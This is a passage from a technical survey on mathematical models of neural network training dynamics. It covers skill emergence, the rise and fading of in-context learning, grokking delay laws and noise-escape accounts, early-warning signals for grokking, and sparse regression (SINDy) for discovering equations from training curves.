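The strength of skill k is then Rₖ = aₖbₖ, the output of a two-weight network. Each example belongs to a single task, so the tasks never interact, and if aₖ and bₖ start equal, each skill follows the logistic equation from the previous section, with the task's frequency as part of its speed:

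dRₖ/dt = 2ηpₖRₖ(S − Rₖ)

Here η is the learning rate and pₖ is the task's frequency. The solution is

Rₖ(t) = S / (1 + (S/Rₖ(0) − 1) e^(−2ηpₖSt))

A real network starts without the functions gₖ and must learn which three of the 32 bits matter. Nam and colleagues assume this only slows learning, so they multiply the exponent by a constant, B². They trained a network on a single task and found that B² = 1/22 fit the curve. They then used the same value for a network that learned five tasks at once.

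If all the skills start at the same strength, B² cancels out of their relative timing, which depends only on the frequencies. The Domino model would give very different times:

| Task | Share of the data | Time to a given level, relative to task 1 (Nam and colleagues) | Finishing time, relative to task 1 (Domino model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 19.6% | 3.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 5.8 | 3 |
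| 4 | 6.4% | 9.2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 13.1 | 5 |

Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons on fresh examples at every step and averaged at least ten runs. The five skills emerged at about the times the equation predicted. Its one fitted constant came from a different network, so this was a held-out test of the onset times. The starting strength also has to be supplied, but it affects the timing only logarithmically.

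The prediction is less accurate after onset, because the real curves take longer to level off than predicted. Several hidden neurons contribute to each skill, and each neuron follows its own S-shaped curve. In a worked example with three neurons, one took about twice as long as the other two, which gave the total a long tail that no single logistic curve has.

The success of this equation is compatible with the Domino effect because the two experiments used different optimizers. Nam and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent, which lets unrelated tasks progress side by side, whereas Liu and colleagues saw the Domino effect with Adam. The right equation therefore depends on the optimizer as well as on the network and the data. Nam and colleagues also used stochastic gradient descent to train a one-layer transformer on data where the frequency of task k fell as k^(−1.9). The time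 at which each skill reached 5% of its full strength grew as k^1.9, as the equation predicts.

Nam and colleagues describe their model as having a single fitted parameter, but they fit one for each kind of curve. In two further experiments, they trained networks to the end and varied the amount of data or the number of hidden neurons. To cover these experiments, they added two more constants, again set on a single task, for a total of three constants across fifteen curves. In the extended model, a network needs about 800 examples of a task to learn it and about 4 hidden neurons to express it. At 800 examples per task, learning the fifth task takes about 17,700 examples in total, because only 4.5% of them belong to it.

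These two predictions were less accurate. When examples of a task were scarce, the network learned less of it than the formula predicted and then improved more abruptly. Narrow networks varied widely from run to run, and occasionally one used its few neurons on a rare task instead of a common one. Both results suggest that tasks interact in a real network, whereas the model is designed to treat them as independent.

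### The abrupt rise of in-context learning

Interactions are essential in models of in-context learning, the ability to use examples in a prompt without changing the weights. In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) trained a small transformer on prompts of eight items, each followed by its label, and then a ninth item whose label the network had to predict. There were 32 possible labels, and at least one of the eight items belonged to the same class as the ninth. The network could memorize which label goes with each class, or it could find a matching item in the prompt and copy its label. Reddy measured the second ability with classes the network had never seen.

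Accuracy on these new classes rose slowly and then jumped to nearly 100%. During the slow phase, the network learned to guess one of the labels in the prompt, which raised its chance of being right from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The jump came when an induction head formed, which is a circuit that spans two attention layers. The first layer copies each item into the position of the label that follows it. In the second layer, the ninth item attends to the label whose position holds a matching item, and the layer passes that label to the output.

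Reddy reduced this process to three numbers. The first, a, is how strongly each label attends to the item before it. The second, b, is how strongly the last item attends to a label with a matching copy. The third, c, is how strongly the output layer turns the label it receives into a prediction. With N pairs in the prompt and M possible labels, the loss is

loss = ln[1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (M − N)e^(−z′)]

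z = c(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N),  z′ = ce^y/(e^y + 2N),  y = be^a/(e^a + N)

Here z is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the prompt, and z′ is its lead over labels not in the prompt. Gradient flow on this loss gives three coupled ODEs for a, b and c.

All three numbers start at zero. Changing a has no effect while b is zero, and changing b has no effect while c is zero, so at first only c grows. As long as b stays near zero, z does too, and the loss can fall only from ln 32 ≈ 3.47 toward ln 8 ≈ 2.08, its value when the network guesses among the labels in the prompt. As c grows, b starts to affect the loss, and then a does, and growth in each strengthens the gradients of the others. The loss then drops steeply but without a bifurcation, just as a logistic curve rises without one.

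The task fixes N and M, so the loss has no constants to fit, but the model reproduces only the shape of the curve and the order of events, not the number of training steps. It also predicts what happens if every possible label appears in every prompt. The initial gradient for c is proportional to M − N, so it becomes zero. Training then starts at a saddle point, where the whole gradient is zero, and small differences in the starting values determine whether the network learns to use the prompt or moves toward a poor solution. When Reddy made this change in the full transformer, it no longer learned the task reliably. In an intermediate model, which kept a full output network but reduced the attention layers to three numbers, training succeeded for two of six seeds.

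For the length of the wait, *The emergence of sparse attention* offers a fitted formula. The paper (2025) trained transformers on a related task, in which they had to recall the partner of an item from a list of pairs, and measured how long the plateau lasted:

T = 0.55 V^0.79 P^2.25

V is the number of different tokens, and P is the number of pairs in the prompt. Doubling the number of pairs makes the wait almost five times as long. The formula has three fitted constants and accounts for 98% of the variation in the measured times, but it predicts only the onset, not the rest of the curve.

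### Why in-context learning can fade

In-context learning lasted in Reddy's networks once it had appeared, but in some other networks it fades with further training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced this fading in a two-layer transformer. Each prompt contained two pictures of handwritten characters with their labels, then a third picture of one of the same two characters. Each of the 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also answer by memorizing the labels. The researchers tested which strategy it was using by swapping the two labels in the prompt. A network that relies on the prompt gives the swapped label instead of the original one, which it would give from memory.

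In-context learning dominated early, and memory gradually replaced it. The two coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. The final strategy still relied partly on the prompt, because the network could recall the right label only if that label appeared somewhere in it.

Experiments on saved checkpoints showed that the two strategies share a circuit. In both, the second layer finds a label in the prompt and copies it to the output. The first layer determines the strategy, because the network learns from the prompt when that layer's heads attend to the previous token and relies on memory when they attend to the current token. Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer in earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, and this barely changed the behavior of checkpoints saved after the initial plateau.

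This sharing helps explain why in-context learning appears even though the network eventually relies on memory instead. On data that only in-context learning could solve, training got stuck on a long plateau. When Singh and colleagues supplied a finished second layer from an ordinary run, the network learned quickly. As the memory strategy slowly develops, it seems to build a part that in-context learning can use first. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

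Their mathematical model has four vectors, a, b, c and d, each with a target value. In-context learning needs a, b and c, while the memory strategy needs d, b and c. The vectors b and c represent the shared second layer, and a and d represent the two uses of the first. The loss is

loss = (E₁ + μ)E₂ + λ|a|²|d|²

where E₁ and E₂ are the errors of in-context learning and the memory strategy. Because the errors are multiplied, reducing either one lowers the loss. But if μ is positive, only a perfect memory strategy can bring the first term to zero. The last term penalizes the network for keeping both a and d. The researchers gave d 160 components and the other vectors 20 each, which makes d slower to learn.

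This comes to 220 variables, but eight are enough to describe the training dynamics. The loss depends on each vector only through its length and its overlap with its target, and under gradient descent, how these eight numbers change depends only on their current values. The student-teacher equations of the previous section rely on the same kind of closure.

In simulations, a, b and c grew first, so the error of in-context learning dropped quickly. Then d slowly caught up, a shrank back toward zero under the penalty, and in-context learning faded. Singh and colleagues chose μ = λ = 0.1 and the lengths of the vectors, and did not report fitting them to the transformer's curves. The timing varied across 12 seeds, but the overall shape stayed much the same, except in some runs that never left the first plateau. Six numbers were chosen for two curves, so a resemblance in shape is weak evidence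 by itself.

Two further results strengthen the case. In the simulation, the memory strategy briefly got worse just as in-context learning was nearly complete. The researchers went back to the transformer's loss curves and found a similar dip, which they had not built the model to explain. The model also predicts that the faster strategy takes over and persists when μ is zero, so in-context learning should last if it can be made as accurate as the memory strategy. To test this, Singh and colleagues changed the matching picture in the prompt, which had been a different drawing of the same character and therefore harder to match. When they used an exact copy of the third picture instead, in-context learning no longer faded. The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer, though in-context learning had only partly faded in the comparison run. The model predicted the direction of this effect,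 but the researchers had to use their own judgment to connect μ to the similarity of the two pictures, and the equation can't be used to calculate how similar they have to be.

The model also leaves out some behavior of slightly more realistic networks. When Singh and colleagues added the usual feedforward layers to their transformer and used fewer drawings per character, in-context learning faded and then came back. This made it hard to tell which strategy the network would eventually settle on, so they used the simpler network for their main analysis.

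Other explanations of the fading are possible. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* attributes it to competition among four algorithms, and finds that changing the prompt length or the amount of training can change which one dominates. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) predicts behavior from a tradeoff between a strategy's performance and its complexity. Such a tradeoff might also explain the exact-copy experiment, because the copies make in-context learning more accurate without making it more complex.

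## Grokking experiments and the prediction of its onset

The standard grokking experiment uses a table of modular arithmetic. In addition modulo 97, sums wrap around at 97 as hours do on a clock, and the table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries, one for each ordered pair of inputs. The network often trains on 30 to 50% of the entries and is tested on the rest. Most experiments use AdamW, a version of Adam in which weight decay shrinks every weight by the same small fraction at each step, separately from the gradient update.

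Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of this table with 30 different seeds. In 29 of the runs, it grokked within 25,000 steps. All 29 networks had fitted their training entries by step 250, but the onset, which they set at 95% test accuracy, came anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000. Test accuracy rose over a few thousand steps, averaging 16% at 3,000 steps before the onset and 82% at 500 steps before it. An equation for grokking therefore has to explain both the long delay and why it can vary threefold under the same training setup.

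### A delay set by shrinking weights

The fast-slow account divides training into two stages. The network first fits the training data quickly, using large weights that amount to a lookup table. The gradient then almost vanishes, so weight decay becomes the main force on the weights. It slowly shrinks them until the network switches to a general solution, which can fit the same data with smaller weights.

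Let W be the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. If the gradient is exactly zero, each step multiplies W by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Over many small steps this becomes

dW/dt = −ηλW,  so  W(t) = W₀e^(−ηλt)

where W₀ is the norm just after fitting and t counts the steps since then. If generalization wins once the norm has fallen to some value Wc, then

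delay = ln(W₀/Wc) / (ηλ)

If the learning rate is 0.001 and the weights shrink tenfold, the delay is about 2,300 steps with a weight decay of 1 and about 23,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1. The size of the memorizing weights matters much less, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of that size.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derived a law of this form and measured delays in a one-layer transformer that trained on half of the table. Their weights shrank about threefold rather than tenfold. The table below applies the idealized formula to their average norms and converts their normalized delays back into steps:

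| Weight decay | W₀/Wc | Delay from the formula | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 9,700 | about 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3,900 | about 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2,400 | about 2,100 |
| 1.0 | 3.2 | 1,150 | about 1,000 |

The formula is accurate to within about 25% in every row. This is a consistency check rather than a forecast, because the formula uses a value of Wc taken from networks that have already grokked.

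At a weight decay of 0.01, no network grokked within 15,000 steps. The runs were too short to show whether this is a separate regime in which regularization is too weak, as the paper treats it, because the formula gives a delay of more than 100,000 steps for a threefold shrinkage of the weights. Weight decay can also be too strong. At 2.0, only three of ten networks grokked, all late, because the weights never grew large enough to leave a gap.

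The formula does worse when other settings change. Cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 should make the onset about ten times later, but it came 57 times later. As the modulus rose from 53 to 127, the measured delay fell by a factor of 3.6, but the delay calculated from the norms fell by a factor of only 1.7.

The norm also shrinks more slowly than it would under weight decay alone. At the standard settings, weight decay reduces the norm by 0.1% per step and the squared norm by 0.2%. The measured squared norm approached its final level at 0.14% per step, so the gradient must still be counteracting weight decay after the network has fitted its data. Truong, Truong and colleagues credit AdamW with speeding up the contraction, but they compare the 0.14% with the 0.1% rate for the norm instead of the 0.2% rate for the squared norm.

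The real forecasts used a final norm and shrinkage rate estimated from the first 50 to 100 steps after fitting. Over 60 seeds, the average error was 34.6%, and 57 of the 60 forecast delays were too long. The actual delays had a standard deviation of only about 19% of their mean, so guessing the average of earlier runs would have given an error of around 15%. A formula can be more useful than an average when the settings change, but these runs didn't test that because all 60 used the same settings.

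### Holding the norm in place

A stronger test is to stop the weight norm from shrinking. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, which shares several authors with the delay-law paper, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) first trained a small network on addition modulo 59 without constraining its norm. The network reached 90% test accuracy at a norm of about 55, which varied by only 1 to 2% when the training fraction changed from 30 to 65%. On its own, this suggests a critical norm.

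They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. If generalization needed the norm to fall to Wc, a network held above Wc would never grok. Instead, every setting led to grokking, after very different waits. The median onset was about 1,500 steps at 0.85 times the critical norm, 4,100 at 1.00, 13,400 at 1.15 and 27,900 at 1.30. Up to a multiple of 1.25, the onset time followed

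T ∝ e^(7.6 W/Wc)

so raising the held norm by a tenth of Wc roughly doubled the wait. The norm controls the speed at which a general solution forms, and Wc is the value it happens to have reached by then in a free run.

A second intervention gives stronger evidence against any equation whose only variable is the weight norm. The researchers rescaled the weights once and then let training continue. Even when they set the norm to 0.7 times its critical value, which should start generalization at once according to the formula, the onset moved by no more than about 15%. The optimizer soon restored the norm. A closed description needs at least one more variable, such as how far the general solution has formed.

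The weight norm may also be a proxy for the scale of the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, since larger weights usually produce larger logits. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking* (2026) tested this under cross-entropy loss by holding the norm fixed and changing only the logit scale. This moved the delay across the whole range that larger norms had produced. Restoring the original logit scale in networks with a raised norm recovered about 85% of the delay. Across a grid of norms and logit scales, logit scale alone explained 97% of the variance in the delay. Squared error fixes how large the outputs should be, so under that loss the norm must affect the delay in some other way.

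LayerNorm, a common component that rescales signals inside a network, weakens the link between weight size and output size. In a transformer with LayerNorm, holding a group of weights at a high norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two. Transformers used in practice generally include LayerNorm or a similar component, so the exponential law probably does not hold unchanged for them.

### Grokking without weight decay

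If the weight decay λ is zero, the idealized delay is infinite. But Mehendale and Chopra observed grokking without weight decay in a network with one hidden layer, squared activations and a squared-error loss. It began at about step 12,700 without weight decay and 13,400 with a weight decay of 0.1. In the default version of this network, the weight norm grew late in training instead of shrinking. Truong, Doan and colleagues describe earlier experiments on handwritten digits and film reviews in which grokking also occurred with no weight decay and a rising norm.

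A different fast-slow equation covers such cases. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) describes a model trained on examples that each have one weak feature that always gives the right label and many random features that carry no information. The weak feature's coefficient is the product of two weights, while each random feature has a single weight. The model first fits most of the training labels through chance correlations with the random features, and takes longer to learn to use the weak feature.

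Let θ be the part of the correct answer that the true feature supplies, ε its strength in the input, and q the share of the label variation that the random features cannot fit. Once the fast stage is over, and if the two weights in the product start equal, θ approximately follows

dθ/dt = 2εqθ(1 − θ) − 2λθ

Without weight decay, this is the logistic equation with r = 2εq. In one experiment, the model had 400 examples and 360 random features, so q was about 0.1. With ε = 0.01, r was 0.002. If θ starts at 0.001, it takes about 4,200 units of time to reach 0.83, roughly the level at which this model gets 95% of test examples right. A weak signal is therefore enough to cause the delay, and the weights don't have to shrink first.

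Weight decay has the opposite effect here to the one it has in the delay law. It slows the growth of θ and lowers its final value to 1 − λ/(εq). In the same experiment, the model never reaches 95% accuracy if weight decay is above about 0.00017, and at 0.001 the stable state is θ = 0. The nonzero state disappears through a true bifurcation, as in the two-weight network with weight decay. The predicted onset times agreed with Gning and Dohmatob's numerical solutions of the full equations on random datasets. Their model assumes that the useful feature is already present in the input, so it doesn't describe how a network discovers one, as a network learning modular addition must.

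### Escape driven by noise

In the fast-slow accounts, training moves steadily toward generalization even while test accuracy is flat. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) propose in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* that a network can instead get stuck in a metastable state, a local minimum of the loss separated from a better one by a barrier. In their account, noise from small-batch training eventually carries the network over the barrier.

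The account borrows its equation from chemistry, where the Arrhenius law describes how heat helps molecules over an energy barrier. The average escape time τ obeys

ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T,  with T proportional to η/B

where ΔE is the height of the barrier, B is the batch size and τ₀ is a constant. The ratio η/B acts as a temperature, because larger steps and smaller batches make training noisier. The dependence is steep. If the barrier multiplies the basic time τ₀ by 100 at one batch size, it multiplies it by 10,000 when the batch is twice as large.

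Ersoy and Wiesner tested this in linear networks with three weight matrices and 170 weights, on data with two features to learn. At this depth, a penalty on large weights creates a barrier between learning one feature and learning both. A network started from random weights learned both in about 10 passes through the data, but one started with only one feature learned stayed in that state for about 5,500 passes before escaping abruptly. When they varied the learning rate η over a tenfold range, the logarithm of the escape time, ln τ, was nearly linear in B/η (R² = 0.991).

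The fit supports noise-driven escape in this network. The connection to ordinary grokking is weaker, because the researchers had to put the network into the trap deliberately, whereas the standard experiment starts from random weights, and because the equation could not predict the escape times in advance. The fitted barrier was 0.15, about fifty times the height they calculated along the easiest path, a difference they attribute to the many other directions in weight space.

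If a single barrier causes the delay, even a perfect equation can give only a distribution of onset times. A trapped network's chance of escaping in the next hundred steps doesn't depend on how long it has been trapped, so the fraction of runs still trapped after t steps is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time to escape. If τ were 10,000 steps, about one run in ten would escape before step 1,050, and about one in ten would still be trapped at step 23,000.

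Lowering the learning rate cannot cleanly separate the two accounts, because it weakens the noise and also slows weight decay. Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate and weight decay is a better test. So is copying one network just after it has fitted its data and training the copies on the same examples in different random orders:

| Experiment | If shrinking weights set the delay | If noise drives an escape |
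|---|---|---|
| Double the batch size | Little change | Much longer wait |
| Use the full training set at every step | Little change | No escape from batch noise |
| Train copies of one checkpoint with different data orders | Similar onsets | Onsets spread as widely as their average |

Existing results cover the second row. Mehendale and Chopra trained transformers on the full training set at every step, and 29 of 30 runs still grokked. Truong, Doan and colleagues also used the full set. Full-batch training can still oscillate, as the central-flow experiments showed, but batch noise is unnecessary for grokking in modular arithmetic. The threefold range of onsets in Mehendale and Chopra's runs must have come from differences between seeds at the start of training.

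The delays measured with small batches are also evidence against escape over a single barrier. Their standard deviation is 19% of the mean, whereas memoryless escape would produce 100%. A single barrier should also make the logarithm of the onset time linear in 1/η, but in the same paper's learning-rate sweep, the slope between the two lowest rates is about a seventh of the slope between the two highest. Ersoy and Wiesner themselves suggest that "grokking" may cover several mechanisms. Noise could still matter in networks that do become trapped.

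### Tests for a phase transition

Physicists typically test whether a sharp change is a phase transition by comparing systems of different sizes, because any finite system changes smoothly at fine enough resolution. In a true transition, the change becomes sharper as the system grows, and the curves for different sizes indicate the same transition point.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this method to modular addition, using the modulus p as the system's size. They trained the same two-layer transformer on 13 prime moduli and 10 training fractions, with 50 seeds for each combination. They measured the order parameter m late in training. It compares how much the network's internal features vary along their five strongest directions with how much they vary along all the others, so it is large when a few directions dominate.

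For each size they calculated

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the brackets are averages over seeds. At a phase transition, curves of U for different sizes should cross at about the same point. They crossed at a training fraction near 0.39, and near 0.42 in a finer sweep that went up to p = 397. The peak variation between seeds also kept growing with p. A power law fitted this growth better than a curve that levels off, by 11.4 points in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second on the Akaike information criterion, where a gap of 10 usually counts as strong evidence.

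It is still unclear whether the transition is abrupt. In the finer sweep, U became negative for the two largest moduli, which is typical of an abrupt transition. But an abrupt transition should also split the seeds into two groups near the boundary, and the researchers saw only one group.

The amount of training data, not time, drives this transition. The result helps predict which networks will generalize, but gives no equation for when they will. It may also depend on the limit of 40,000 steps per run. The wait before generalization grows quickly as the training set shrinks, so some networks that seemed to have too little data to generalize might have done so later.

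*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) places a network's weights on an artificial random graph. When a weight's gradient is unusually large, the method passes part of it to the weight's neighbors, which may then pass on part of theirs. The size of the largest of these cascades, or avalanches, grows roughly as N^D, where N is the number of weights. Across eight network sizes, from 81 to 2,001 weights, D was 0.90 before the networks learned the task and 1.20 afterward. With random gradients, D was 0.99.

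The main experiment trained and tested networks on the same four inputs, the only ones possible for its XOR task, so it did not involve grokking in the usual sense. Wang cites a companion study for the same pattern in modular addition. D also cannot serve as a variable in an equation for one training run, because it describes how avalanches change across networks of different sizes and no single network has a value of D.

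### Metrics that have not settled

Many studies describe a network's solution by measuring it at the moment of grokking. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) tested whether such measurements still hold as training continues. It measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions a weight matrix substantially uses. Effective rank equals k when the matrix uses k directions equally.

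In small networks trained on modular arithmetic, the effective rank of the input embeddings at the onset was three to five times its eventual value. In transformers the ratio was 1.3 to 1.5. Effective rank was most misleading for two settings with slightly different weight norms, where it was about 46 and 48 at the onset. After much longer training, the first was still near 42, in a network that had only partly generalized, while the second had fallen to 12. Judged at the onset, the two would have looked like the same kind of solution. Effective rank at the onset is also a poor candidate variable for a closed equation, since nearly equal values led to very different outcomes.

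The fall came at least 10,000 steps after the onset in the small networks, but the timing depended on the architecture. In one transformer, 87% of the fall had already happened by the onset, and adding only LayerNorm reduced this to 25%. Truong also warns that a metric can level off and then fall again, so a long run does not prove that it has settled.

Mehendale and Chopra found a shorter lag in their transformer. The effective rank of one of its main weight matrices fell fastest about 900 steps after the onset, whether the onset came early or late. They then tested whether low rank causes grokking by limiting the rank from the start. A limit of 32 on that matrix left the average onset almost unchanged, at 14,350 steps compared with 14,100 in a matched control. Limits on the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. An equation in which falling rank drives generalization would therefore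 put events in the wrong order, at least in these networks.

### Warning signals

A warning signal has to meet fewer requirements than an equation of motion. It only has to change before the onset in runs that will grok, and not change in runs that won't. An equation must also predict when the onset will occur and what will happen if someone alters the run. The delay formula is often inaccurate, but it predicts that doubling the weight decay should roughly halve the delay, while a threshold on a warning signal gives no such prediction.

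A signal can precede grokking by thousands of steps and still be useless for predicting it. For example, an alarm that went off at step 500 of every run would have preceded all 29 onsets in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers by at least 6,000 steps, but it would also have gone off in every run that never grokked.

Notsawo and colleagues made an early attempt in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023). They noticed that networks which later grokked often showed slow oscillations in the loss early in training, and used the strength of these oscillations as a predictor. This predictor indicates whether a network will grok if training continues, but not when.

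In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) follow the probabilities that a network gives to the correct answers for 100 training examples. Over short windows of training, they fit a linear rule that predicts each measurement of these probabilities from the one before. When the rule suddenly fits badly, the network may be about to change. They report false alarms for this signal as well as lead times.

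On 17 test runs, of which five grokked, the size of the misfit separated the two groups well. A randomly chosen grokking run would score higher than a randomly chosen non-grokking run about 93% of the time. Turning the score into an alarm was harder:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit above 5 times its baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
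| Above 10 times, in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Above 20 times, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

Only four of ten alarms were correct under the middle rule, which the researchers had chosen beforehand. The 95% interval for its median lead time ran from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the same rule detected no grokking runs. The researchers present the misfit as a way to find periods worth inspecting and do not claim it is a general predictor.

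*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) measures the commutator defect, which is how much the result of two training updates depends on their order, in networks trained on SCAN, a task of translating simple commands into sequences of actions. In all 11 runs with a detectable signal, the defect rose before the network grokked. The lead time was fit by 0.149 T^1.18, where T is the time of grokking, with an R² of 0.99.

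This formula cannot hold in general. For any T above about 39,000 steps, it gives a lead time longer than T, which would put the warning before the start of training. The slowest runs took about 115,000 steps. The signal came at roughly step 800 in the fastest runs and step 3,000 in the slowest, although their grokking times differed by a factor of almost 70. A small error in timing the signal would therefore cause a large error in the forecast. Since 12 of the 13 runs grokked, the experiment also provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

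A more natural predictor, how closely the weights match the periodic waves that solve modular addition, failed because it gave false alarms. Mehendale and Chopra found that this match increased before the onset in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also increased in all seven that never did and in all five simpler networks trained on random labels, which had no rule to learn.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested such signals more strictly on 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. Each forecaster could raise only one alarm per run, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the grokking delay.

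Howe then tested the forecasters on runs in which an intervention had changed the usual relation between the weight norm and generalization. The norm's median warning time fell to zero, and the combined forecaster also failed because it used the norm to avoid false alarms. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave thousands of steps of warning. But in modular arithmetic, where some networks developed the right internal structure but still failed to generalize, no forecaster could stay within the 5% limit. Another probe, which needed no labels, at first gave 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed a preregistered test on new runs and turned out to have mostly detected the intervention.

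Using knowledge of the mechanism restored some of the lost forecasting performance. Howe combined the simpler probe with a range of norms in which earlier experiments had shown that generalization was possible, and did not fit that range to the new data. Under the same interventions, this forecaster missed no grokking runs and gave a median warning of 12,400 steps.

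## Regressing equations from training curves, and the noise in derivatives

Researchers either derived the equations in the earlier sections from theory or guessed them. Regression automates part of this work by using an algorithm to choose the terms from the measured curve. *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced the best-known version, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). SINDy assumes that the true equation has only a few terms, which holds for many physical systems and may or may not hold for training.

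### Sparse regression on a logistic curve

The user first chooses observables and assumes that their rates of change depend only on their current values. Suppose the only observable is x, the accuracy on some skill, and that it follows the logistic equation dx/dt = 0.01x(1 − x), which the user doesn't know. The user estimates dx/dt at several moments, usually from the difference between nearby readings. Say the estimates are 0.0010 per step at x = 0.1, 0.0025 at x = 0.5 and 0.0009 at x = 0.9. The last two are exact, but the first should be 0.0009.

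The user then lists candidate terms, called the library. Here they are 1, x and x². The algorithm calculates every candidate at every reading and looks for the coefficients in

dx/dt = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x²

that minimize the sum of squared errors. With three readings and three coefficients, it can fit the estimates perfectly, error included. Next it sets every coefficient below a chosen cutoff to zero, fits the remaining ones again, and repeats this until no more terms drop out. A cutoff of 0.001 removes the constant. Finally, the user simulates the result, here from a starting accuracy of 0.0001:

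| Equation | Constant | Coefficient of x | Coefficient of x² | Simulated steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equation | 0 | 0.01000 | −0.01000 | 921 |
| First fit | 0.00014 | 0.00956 | −0.00969 | 432 |
| Fit without the constant | 0 | 0.01017 | −0.01020 | 906 |

The false constant is about 70 times smaller than the other coefficients, but it cuts the predicted wait by more than half because the true rate of change is so small early on. At x = 0.0001 the true rate is only a millionth per step, and the constant adds 140 times that. The first fit matches the three measured rates exactly, so judging the equations by their errors on those rates would favor it. Simulating from the start of the run shows that its predicted wait is too short.

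A suitable cutoff depends on the units of time. NGC-Learn's *Sparse Identification of Non-linear Dynamical Systems*, a software tutorial, uses a cutoff of 0.02 for simulated physical systems. That cutoff would delete every term if applied to the logistic curve above. Measuring time in hundreds of steps avoids this by multiplying the coefficients by 100. Brunton and colleagues recommend testing a range of cutoffs on data held back from the fit and looking for the point where extra terms stop adding much accuracy.

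A training run is a transient, meaning that it passes through each stage once and then settles. *Multi-objective SINDy for parameterized model discovery from single transient trajectory data* (Lemus and Herrmann, 2024) supplements such data with the system's known resting states. If x = 0 and x = 1 were known to be resting states, the constant would have to be zero and the other two coefficients would have to sum to zero, leaving only r to fit. The three readings above would then give r = 0.0101 and a wait of 911 steps. Lemus and Herrmann found that imposing many such facts as strict constraints made the regression ill-conditioned, so that small changes in the data could shift the coefficients a lot. They penalize violations instead. In a real network, the upper resting state may be unknown, since weight decay can hold a skill below its ceiling.

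### When the library lacks the right term

SINDy can't return a term that the user left out of the library. The review *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main limits of such methods. It matters for training curves because some of the equations derived from theory contain terms that a library of polynomials would omit. For example, in a linear network with three weight matrices, the speed of learning is proportional to u^(4/3)(s − u), where u is the learned strength of a pattern and s is its final strength.

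Suppose a user measures this speed without noise at values of u spread evenly from 0 to 1, with s = 1, and gives the algorithm the candidate terms 1, u and u². The best fit has a negative constant, so a simulation that starts at 0.001 never learns the pattern. If the cutoff removes the constant, the fit accounts for 94% of the variation in the measured speeds. But it predicts that the pattern will be half learned after about 3,150 steps, compared with the true figure of 9,145 in the earlier example. The parabola goes wrong mainly near zero, where the network spends most of the time before it learns the pattern.

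Symbolic regression builds formulas out of basic operations such as addition, multiplication and powers, instead of using a fixed library. *Deep Symbolic Regression for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Thamban, 2023) describes a common approach, in which a program starts with a population of formulas, keeps those that fit best, and mutates and recombines them. It could in principle find u^(4/3), but the number of possible formulas grows very quickly with their length. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) narrowed the search by checking for simplifying properties such as symmetry. It recovered all 100 equations in a set from a physics textbook, compared with 71 for earlier public software. *Learning dynamical systems from data* (Tabish, Chada and Klus, 2024) keeps a list of candidate terms but lets the algorithm tune constants inside them, such as α in sin(αx). The same method could tune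 an unknown exponent.

The user may also have chosen the wrong observables. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them, can learn observables from the data. Researchers have combined autoencoders with SINDy, so that these numbers must also obey a simple equation. In *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025), a SINDy network trained on images returned a linear equation from some random starting weights and an equation containing a sine from others. A learned equation is also hard to compare with the true one when their coordinates differ, so *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning* (2026) first translates its learned equations back into the true coordinates.

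*Robust Moment Identification for Nonlinear PDEs via a Neural ODE Approach* (2025) comes closest to addressing the closure problem in training. It learns a change of coordinates in which the future values of a few averages depend only on their current values, even when this isn't true of the original averages. For a neural network, the raw data could be the weights or internal signals at each checkpoint. A single run with 100 checkpoints would supply only 100 examples, which is very few for learning both the coordinates and an equation.

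### What researchers have tried on training runs

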